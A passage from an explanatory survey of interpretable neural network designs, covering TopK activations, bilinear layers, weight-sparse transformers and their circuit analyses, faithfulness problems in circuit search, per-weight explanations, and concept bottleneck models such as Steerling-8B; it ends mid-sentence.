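However, exact sparsity doesn't guarantee that each surviving neuron has one meaning. A neuron could be among the top eight in one text because of dogs and in another because of boats. The automated score is a rather weak test of this, for much the same reason as the human ratings. GPT-4o-mini bases its description on the strongest activations, and the procedure picks active test examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. The test therefore includes few weak activations, where unrelated meanings turned up in the SoLU study. A low score could also mean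 either that a neuron has several meanings or that GPT-4o-mini described it badly.

Korznikov and colleagues partly filled this gap by examining 20 random neurons at several levels of activation. They found a specific concept for each, including planning verbs such as "brainstorm", loud noises, and the moral at the end of a story. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and they judged their own model.

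They also tested whether the neurons affect the output. Given a sentence about a hungry boy named Jack who goes looking for something, the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. A search found 11 neurons that still produced 95% of that probability when all the others were set to zero. Switching off those 11 instead cut the probability to a fifth of its original value. Setting a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough to reach 95%, and the median size was 12.

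Small circuits are partly built into this design, since at most 40 neurons across the five layers can fire on any one token. The result is still useful, because explaining a prediction requires looking at only about a dozen neurons, most of which seem to have a recognisable meaning. The neurons' outputs can still overlap, because they pass through an ordinary residual stream with 256 dimensions.

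Korznikov and colleagues tested the effect of having fewer neurons by training an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer with 8,192. Each sparse neuron was associated mainly with about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each neuron in the smaller layer mainly combined about 150 sparse ones. One neuron in the smaller layer combined sparse neurons for parts of the body, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. This resembles what the superposition hypothesis predicts, and the model was trained on language rather than artificial features. But the smaller layer was trained only to imitate the sparse one, so ordinary training might still produce polysemantic neurons in some other way.

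Researchers can also use a model with known neurons to test other interpretability tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one layer and gave it the correct number of directions and sparsity. Even so, its best matches for the neurons' true output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465, where 1 means the same direction. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

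### TopK in larger models

It is uncertain how well this approach would work beyond children's stories. For *TopK Language Models* (2025), Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues trained models with up to 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They applied TopK to the vectors passed between layers instead of to the MLP neurons. In all but the last two layers, TopK kept 64 of each vector's 1,024 or 2,048 numbers. This gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which it normally lacks.

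In models with a replaced activation function, individual coordinates responded to a narrower range of tokens than in ordinary models. Strengthening a coordinate that responded to the word "work" made the model write about work. But responding to a narrow range of tokens isn't the same as having a single meaning. A coordinate that represented German text would have one meaning but respond to thousands of different tokens.

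Performance fell considerably. In the largest model, perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token, rose from 9.3 to 11.6 on new text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%, fell from 64% to 33%. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the constraint does not materially degrade performance, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The model did nearly match the ordinary one on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, but the ordinary model scored only 53%. These results don't show that TopK in the MLP layers would reduce performance as much, since constraining the residual stream restricts everything that one layer can pass to the next.

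Finding the largest activations also takes time. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) reports timings for a variant of Google's Gemma 2 9B that keeps about 2% of its MLP activations. An ordinary MLP block took 33 milliseconds. Adding the selection step raised that to 89 milliseconds with an older method and 38 with a faster one.

### Bilinear layers: reading the weights

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the activation function would make it hard to tell from the weights how a layer computes new features from old ones. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, explains the difficulty by treating ReLU as a switch that multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by 1 or 0. Finding out which requires calculating the weighted sum for the particular input. There is no general way to express the switches in terms of the input features,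 so researchers can't separate the layer's computation into simple interactions between those features.

A bilinear layer replaces the switch with a second weighted sum. Its neurons compute

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where W and V are matrices of weights and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Many current open models already use a close relative, (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), in which σ is a smooth activation function. The bilinear layer simply leaves out σ.

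Neuron a multiplies two numbers, wₐ·x and vₐ·x, where wₐ and vₐ are its rows in W and V. This product equals xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x. Now choose any direction in the layer's output, such as the one that raises the score of the digit 5, and let cₐ be the amount that neuron a contributes to that direction. Adding up the neurons gives

output in that direction = xᵀQx, with Q = the sum over neurons of cₐwₐvₐᵀ.

Each entry of Q is the weight on the product of two inputs. Since x₁x₂ is the same as x₂x₁, one can average Q with its transpose without changing the output. The resulting symmetric matrix has eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, which are at right angles to each other, and real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Therefore

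xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term depends on a single direction in the input, and the size of its eigenvalue shows how much weight it has. This step is exact and requires no data.

The simplest example is a neuron that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂. Its symmetric matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. One eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue +½, and the other is (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. So

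x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. If only one input is 1, both terms are ¼ and cancel. A positive and a negative eigenvalue of equal size can therefore act together as a logical AND, which gives an output only when both inputs are present.

### What the eigenvectors look like

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a network with one bilinear layer that recognises handwritten digits. For each digit, only a few eigenvalues were large, and their eigenvectors formed recognisable images. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues showed its top stroke in different positions, and the next two showed its lower part. Those with negative eigenvalues were less intuitive but generally showed strokes that count against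 a 5. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

Networks of the same size that started from different random weights also had similar top eigenvectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. This is evidence that they learned similar computations, not only similar activations. But the task is easy and the network has only one layer, which favours universality.

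Training the network without random noise in the images made the eigenvectors harder to read, because they emphasized stray pixels near the edges, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used their analysis of the weights to construct faint patterns that made the network mistake other digits for a 3. Random rearrangements of the same patterns were much less effective, which suggests that the eigenvectors affect the network's decisions.

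In another test, they trained a bilinear network on a puzzle set by the researcher Stephen Casper. The network labels an image by whether it resembles either a particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that image. A single eigenvector dominated, and it showed the target image. Earlier researchers had solved the puzzle for Casper's original network using the training data and a hint. The eigenvector method needs neither, but it doesn't work on the original network, which isn't bilinear.

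### Bilinear layers in language models

Choosing an output direction is easy in a digit classifier because there is one for each digit. In the middle of a language model, nobody knows in advance which directions are meaningful. Pearce and colleagues got theirs from sparse autoencoders, which depend on data, so their analysis of the layer's weights is exact but starts from features that another method found.

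In a six-layer model of children's stories, Pearce and colleagues studied a feature that fires on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. The weights showed that it responds to a negation together with a negative sentiment, as in "not bad". Neither input has much effect alone. The matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66, much like the multiplication example. An estimate of the feature's activity from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with its actual activity. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit.

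A broader test covered many features in this model and in two others with 162 and 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75. This figure includes only inputs on which the feature is active, and correlations are generally lower when it is inactive. The correlation also depends on the sparse autoencoder. In one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. A low correlation could therefore be due to a poor autoencoder rather than a complicated layer.

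An eigenvector can have more than one meaning. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) point out in *Weight-based Decomposition* that squaring removes the sign, so an input that matches the positive part of an eigenvector has the same effect as one that matches the negative part. For example, one eigenvector for the digit 1 seemed to represent strokes with different slants. In a small language model, the main eigenvector for the word "swim" responded both to phrases such as "love to" and to putting on clothes, as in "swimsuit".

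They expect the problem to be worse in language than in images because each text contains so few of the possible features. The eigenvectors of a matrix must also be at right angles to each other, and there can't be more of them than there are input dimensions. If a layer's inputs contain more features than that, in overlapping directions, the eigenvectors can't match them all. So the change makes the weights easier to analyse but doesn't remove superposition.

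### Cost and conversion

In models with about 30 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU, the usual gated layer, reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training data. Because bilinear layers run slightly faster, the difference almost disappeared when both models trained for the same time, with losses of 1.337 and 1.336. Bilinear layers hurt performance much less than TopK or SoLU without LayerNorm, but nobody in these studies trained a bilinear language model of the size that companies deploy.

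According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), the practical obstacle is that deployed models still use gated layers with an activation function, so a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues' results suggest that an existing model can be converted with much less training. They took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually turned its activation function into a straight line during 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its activation function. The conversion used 400 million tokens in total, compared with 3 trillion for the original training.

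### Stacked layers

The eigenvector method becomes much harder to use when one bilinear layer feeds another, because each eigenvector of the second layer becomes an output direction for the first, with its own full set of eigenvectors. The earlier paper by Pearce and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer digit-recognition network with some success. For the digit 6, sharp strokes typical of a 6 raised the score, while vague shapes resembling a 6 lowered it. They suggest that this helps the network reject other digits that look a bit like a 6. But with a width of 300, each output has 300 eigenvectors after one layer, 90,000 after two and 27 million after three, so they don't expect this version of the method to scale to large models.

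A later method avoids the explosion by analysing all layers together. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, trained a three-layer bilinear network to recognise house numbers in street photographs. At each point between layers, their algorithm finds the directions that matter to the network's final output. They could discard about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. The effective number of dimensions was between 83 and 229 when they analysed each layer separately, but between 2 and 13 when they analysed the network as a whole.

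However, the structure was unusually simple. In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight was on products of a feature with a constant, so these layers were almost linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace features back to the pixels and obtain recognisable digits, but it is unclear how well the method would work if every layer combined features in complicated ways. They expect deeper models to be harder to interpret. Their networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers, although the paper describes the accuracy as equal.

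The softmax in a transformer's attention is a further obstacle. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the product of two linear attention patterns, so that both main components of the transformer become polynomials. This let them calculate a similarity score for two networks from the weights alone. The score is 1 exactly when the networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor, regardless of how each divides the computation among its neurons.

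This avoids having to match individual neurons when studying universality, and it can reveal differences that ordinary data would miss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared. Comparisons on clean images did not reveal the change, but their score detected it and linked it to the digit 9.

The score treats inputs as random numbers from a normal distribution, which real images and texts don't resemble. Two networks could therefore get a low score because they differ on inputs that never occur in practice. The score also compares whole functions and doesn't explain what either network computes. The largest language model Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested it on was a two-layer transformer.

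## Experiments that set most weights to zero

Even when a neuron has a single clear meaning, its role in a mechanism can be hard to work out. In an ordinary transformer whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, each MLP neuron has 2,048 incoming weights and 2,048 outgoing ones, and almost none of them are zero, whatever the activation function. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI in which nearly every weight is exactly zero, and then checked whether people could follow the remaining connections.

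### Training with few connections

The models are close relatives of GPT-2, and most have eight layers. They learned to predict Python code that larger OpenAI models had written.

Training starts from a dense network. After each update, the training program keeps the entries furthest from zero in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still calculates an update for every position in the matrix. The same rule applies to token embeddings and biases. Gao and colleagues also limit the activations, but much less severely, allowing about 1 in 4 to be nonzero.

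Spreading a concept over many units uses more of the limited number of nonzero weights. Suppose ten neurons depend on whether the text is inside a quoted string. If one dimension of the residual stream carries this information, the neurons need ten weights in total to read it. If 50 dimensions carry it, they need 500. A dense network has those weights anyway, but a sparse network has to take them from other uses, so training should favour putting a concept in as few places as possible.

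The limit also gives the residual stream a privileged basis. Rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros generally produces one with hardly any zeros, so a rotated model would exceed the limit. Individual dimensions of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call residual channels, are therefore more likely to have a meaning of their own.

The model keeps one dense component, a table of how likely each token is to follow the previous one, and adds the table's entries directly to the output scores. The table is easy to interpret, and the sparse weights don't have to store the same statistics.

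### How much smaller the circuits are

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, it chooses a single or a double quote to close a string. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, so that it can choose `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do each task. Each unit, or node, is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

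The search learns a mask with one number for each node. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the search fixes the node at its average activation over the training text. Gradient descent can't adjust an on/off switch because it has no slope, so the search substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. It minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node it keeps, and ends with the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. A last step rescales the circuit's output scores to improve their calibration, though Gao and colleagues aren't sure this is justified in general.

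On average across the tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same training loss. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so by this test the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The larger model has more positions for the same number of nonzero weights, and fewer of them per neuron. Training on more data also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

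Counting edges can make sparse models look simpler than they are, however. If 20 neurons read from 20 channels, a dense model has 400 edges between them and a sparse one has far fewer, but a person still has 40 nodes to interpret. For *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers, then trained them further to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising individual classes then contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the original model's. But while the original circuits had used an average of 15% of the model's nodes, that share rose by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points after the weights were removed. This shows that fewer edges alone are poor evidence of a simpler mechanism. It doesn't show that training under a limit on nonzero weights is useless, because these networks had presumably spread out their concepts before they lost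 any weights.

### How a circuit closes a string

Gao and colleagues worked out by hand what the circuit does for three tasks, which took about a day's work per task. The clearest circuit, the one for quotes, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the model has read `print("hello` and must now close the string. The opening bracket and the quote after it form one token in the model's vocabulary.

1. The embedding of that token writes to residual channels that differ for single and double quotes.
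2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels into two signals. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote. The final token's query is almost constant, so the head reads mainly from that position whatever the intervening text is.
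4. The head copies the second signal to the final token. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

The two neurons thus divide the work between finding the quote and recording its type, and the attention head brings the results together.

Parts of this explanation hold outside the task. Across the training text, the channel the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this node because it is so clear, and that others have more than one meaning. They also replaced the query with a constant throughout the training text, which raised the loss about 18% as much as removing the query altogether. Calling the query "almost constant" is therefore a good simplification, but not exact.

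The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think 41 connections are few enough that someone might be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. That would be a big advance, because a search that starts from a task can only find circuits for behaviours somebody has thought of. But Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computations remain uninterpreted.

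### A prediction from the bracket circuit

In another task, the sparse model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested, and it does so without really counting.

An attention channel responds to each opening bracket. The head containing that channel gives nearly equal attention to every token, so its output is an average over the text so far. If k of the n tokens are opening brackets, the output is roughly proportional to k/n. The model uses this output as a measure of nesting depth. A head in a later layer makes two closing brackets more likely if the output is above a threshold.

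An average is a bad way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose a flat list has one opening bracket and a nested list has two. After 20 tokens, the average is 0.05 for the flat list and 0.10 for the nested one, so a threshold between these values separates them. After 100 tokens, the average for the nested list is 0.02, which is lower than the value for the short flat list. Given this circuit, the model should therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets.

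Gao and colleagues found that the full model, with nothing removed, can close a nested list with only one bracket. These errors varied with the strength of the channel that carries the average. They also predicted the opposite mistake. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

This is better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit. For one small behaviour, it meets Sharkey and colleagues' demanding standard of prediction.

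Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Universality, if it held, would be useful in this way, because a weakness found in a readable model could be expected in models that are much harder to read. The dense models may fail because they average brackets too, but nobody traced the mechanism in them, and the cause could be different. More generally, Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have trouble with the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens are about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models with different seeds. In Gurnee and colleagues' terms, this is functional agreement, which does not show whether the models use the same algorithm.

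The description of the bracket circuit also simplifies it. Gao and colleagues left out components that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels they kept have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the omitted components have another 1,217. They only partly explain how the model tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

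### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This is mainly because graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its specialised matrix units, but only about 60 trillion on the general-purpose units that can handle scattered weights efficiently. Many neurons also stop working during training, which wastes more computation.

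Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even custom chips couldn't close the gap, because the wiring needed to send each weight to its own place takes up room. They don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They hope instead for a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers could then study the circuits in these models to learn what to look for in larger dense models.

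Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the 124 million parameters in the smallest GPT-2. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described this limit as a challenge.

Sparse models of feasible size are also still hard to understand in some ways. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts remain spread over several nodes, which also do other jobs. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they fire. One node in the bracket task has three levels of activity, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list, so describing only when it is active would miss part of its meaning.

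### From sparse models to dense ones

Since people will keep using dense models, Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of *bridges*, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

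Besides rewarding accurate translation of the activations, training adjusts the sparse model so that hybrid models, which begin in one network and cross a bridge into the other, give nearly the same predictions as the original dense model. If the sparse layers computed something unrelated to the dense ones, the hybrids would probably perform badly. Two networks with L layers can be combined in 2^L ways, so the training covers only hybrids with a single crossing.

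Next, they used the bridges to change the dense model's behaviour. In a bridged sparse model, they found a channel for the type of quote. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, calculated how the channel's value would change if the quote were single, and sent this difference across the bridge. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment changed whether the model ended a line of code with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

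The dense model evidently has a direction that affects its choice of quote mark, and the sparse model helped to find it. That isn't enough to conclude that the two models use the same circuit, and two selected examples in a four-layer model are weak evidence of how often bridges would work. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a separate sparse model. They approximate a dense weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices,

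W ≈ AB.

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a small unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Yan and colleagues replaced each of the 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with a pair of matrices like A and B, then adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model had 26.8 million nonzero weights and a loss of 3.44. They also used Gao and colleagues' method to train a model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. It reached a loss of 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text.

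The two approaches gave circuits of similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, deleting the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly affected its performance or even improved it, so the circuit was not necessary by the OpenAI study's test. This gives some reason to doubt circuits found in weight-sparse models, but the evidence is limited because only about 68% of this model's weights were zero and it had no limit on activations. Yan and colleagues also tried their factorisation on a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix.

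An alternative that takes little compute is to leave the weights dense and cut links between tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models with up to 7 billion parameters to use fewer attention links. The trained models kept at most about 0.4% of the links with little increase in loss, and some circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges.

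Whether dense and sparse models appear to share circuits also depends on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained both kinds of model to predict steps in short formal proofs. On a scale from 0 (no shared heads) to 1 (identical sets), the ten most important attention heads in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero overlapped by 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by their order in the list. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

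They also compared groups of connections, sorted by layer and type, and found an overlap of 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap was above chance. A low overlap doesn't prove that the algorithms differ, and even a high one, such as 0.67, must be compared with a null baseline before it counts as evidence for a shared circuit.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

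A circuit is *faithful* if it shows what the full model does. A low loss on the task doesn't guarantee this, because the search changes the network as it removes nodes and may assemble a new mechanism from the remaining parts.

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a mentored research scheme, looked for such cases while replicating the OpenAI study. The replication trained models on short stories and tested them on tasks involving pronouns and question marks. The study's main result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. The replication counted nodes, so the advantage wasn't just due to counting edges. The circuits also looked interpretable.

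The researcher then ran the search on a nonsense task. The normal task is to predict "she" after a phrase with a woman's name, such as "when Rita went out", and "he" after one with a man's name. In the nonsense version, the correct answer was "when" for a woman and "is" for a man. No sensible model of English does this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The normal task needed about 10 nodes. A small circuit that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the model had a mechanism for that task.

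Circuits for sensible tasks could also be misleading. In the full model, one attention head read mainly from the name. In the pruned model, it gave equal attention to every token and still worked, because pruning had kept only nodes that fire on names and hardly at all elsewhere. Other nodes changed meaning. One responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. Someone interpreting these circuits would describe steps that the original model didn't take.

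The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman. On these, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The second method always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on that method alone. The researcher ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched, so the search had often found a mechanism that fails where the full model usually succeeds.

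Normalisation can also make circuits look too small. Removing nodes shrinks the vector in the residual stream, and the final normalisation step scales it back up, which amplifies the surviving nodes' contributions. When the researcher held the scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. These larger circuits handled the same-gender sentences better in a wide model but worse in a narrower one, so this correction doesn't solve the problem.

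Unlike the original study, the replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average. The researcher chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for a simple pronoun task. So the exact failure rates may not apply to the OpenAI circuits. But Gao and colleagues report that their own circuits don't pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with ones from other inputs. Using the average removes all variation between inputs at once and is an easier test to pass.

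The replication's author emphasises that these results show a problem with the method of finding circuits and reveal little about sparse training itself. They also don't affect tests on the full model, like the one with long lists. The sixteenfold difference in circuit size is now in doubt because it comes from the faulty search. The author suggests repeating the comparison with a search that rewards faithfulness. Another researcher proposed removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of nodes during the search, because with a fixed set, the search can pick removals whose errors happen to cancel.

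### One weight at a time

Studying each weight on ordinary text avoids the search for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain when a single weight matters across the whole range of a model's training text.

They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read those places and wrote up to 100 short Python rules to describe them. One rule was simply that the current token is "import" or "from". To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and calculated

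recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full),

where L_full is the loss of the intact model, L_removed the loss without the weight, and L_rule the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010 and the rule brings it back to 2.001, recovery is 0.9.

A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the damage and its opposite recovered at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applies would recover all the damage without explaining anything. A random rule within this limit would score at most about 0.5. The stricter version of the test required a reliably high average on ten separate samples of new text.

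| Model | Training text | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from the OpenAI study | Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from the replication | Short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from the replication | Short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | General text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All these percentages refer to nonzero weights. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, figures that correspond to the easier test.

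The two models from the replication give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Between them, sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable rule from 1.5% to 9.6%. The sparse model also has about one-fiftieth as many nonzero weights to explain. The OpenAI model's figure is higher, perhaps partly because Python is more regular than English.

The result did not depend on a particular threshold. Replacing Gemini with other language models changed the percentages by up to 30 points on the easier test but kept the four models in the same order. Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but this is true only if one counts the weights set to zero.

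Some of the failures may be due to the rules, which can use only a few nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit had a best score of −0.98 with rules based only on the current token, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the rules could also use the previous eight tokens. Such rules can't easily express that a passage is about a person, for example, so weights that depend on meaning would count as uninterpretable.

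Dense models are at a further disadvantage because they spread their computations across many more weights, so removing one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to distinguish from noise. Sparse training is partly meant to change this. Still, the low scores for dense models don't show that their computations lack simple explanations, because those explanations may involve groups of weights.

In the sparse models, single weights can reveal detail that a neuron's activations don't show. For example, one neuron in the story model fires on verbs of speech such as "whispered". Several of its strongest incoming weights raise its activity on such verbs, while others lower it on "thought" and "believed", which might otherwise be mistaken for verbs of speech. Some of the rules for when these weights matter fell short of the 75% threshold. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters.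 Knowing that a weight is important at the word "import", for example, does not explain what the network computes there.

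## Models trained to pass their predictions through named concepts

Researchers find the rules for single weights, and the explanations of neurons and circuits, by studying a network after training. To build a *concept bottleneck*, they choose the concepts first and then train the network to use them.

Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020. The network first scores a list of concepts that people have named, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier might score "red wings" and "short beak" before it chooses a species. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answer, and penalises errors in either. If the last step is a weighted sum, a user can see how much each concept contributed to the answer.

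Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey designs that make a language model interpretable from the start. They sort them into five overlapping groups:

- *Functional transparency* builds a model from operations simple enough to read, such as a sum of curves that each depend on one input.
- *Concept alignment* ties internal variables to concepts that people understand. Concept bottlenecks belong here.
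- *Representational decomposability* keeps different kinds of information in separate parts of a vector, for example with one vector for each sense of a word.
- *Explicit modularisation* sends inputs to separate modules, as mixtures of experts do.
- *Latent sparsity* limits which units or connections are active, as weight-sparse transformers do.

Some parts of a concept bottleneck model have meanings chosen in advance. With a sparse model, researchers still have to find out what the connections do, even if there are few of them.

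A list of concepts is not enough to predict text well. Knowing that a passage is about court proceedings helps to predict the next word, but it doesn't settle whether that word is singular or what the defendant is called. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with 623 concepts on children's stories. The one that predicted tokens from concepts alone had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Most concept-based language models therefore add a second channel for information the concepts don't cover. In their survey, Gao and colleagues describe this as giving up some fidelity for capability, since the explanation no longer covers everything that affects the output.

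The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes it most fully.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for ordinary training text, so Madsen and colleagues built one in three steps.

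1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 tokens, and had a language model from the company Mistral describe each chunk with short tags.
2. They grouped the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity and discarded the incoherent ones. The Mistral model named the rest, and near-duplicates were merged.
3. They trained a smaller model to assign the resulting 33,732 concepts to new text, then ran it over 1.5 trillion tokens.

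People checked the names in two stages. First, they saw only the words that were unusually common in text with a given concept. They found a recognisable concept in the words in 55% of their responses, and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. Then, for 34 concepts, they rated how well several names fitted the words, without knowing where each name came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts.

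This is good evidence for the names, but it doesn't show that the third step assigned them to the right text. To test that, another language model rated the assigned concepts, giving them an average of 2.94 out of 5. A rating of 2, meaning the concept is at least minimally present, counted as a success.

Models can mislabel even simple concepts. Barbiero and colleagues tested three vision-language models on pictures of a digit in increasingly strong shades of red. The models often ranked the pictures incorrectly, and two sometimes changed their answer when the researchers swapped the pictures' positions. Steerling's labels came from a different kind of model, so these results suggest that its labels could be wrong but don't show how often.

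### How the concept module splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It works through a text in blocks of 64 tokens. An ordinary transformer passes the final vector h at each position straight to the output layer, but Steerling first divides it into three parts:

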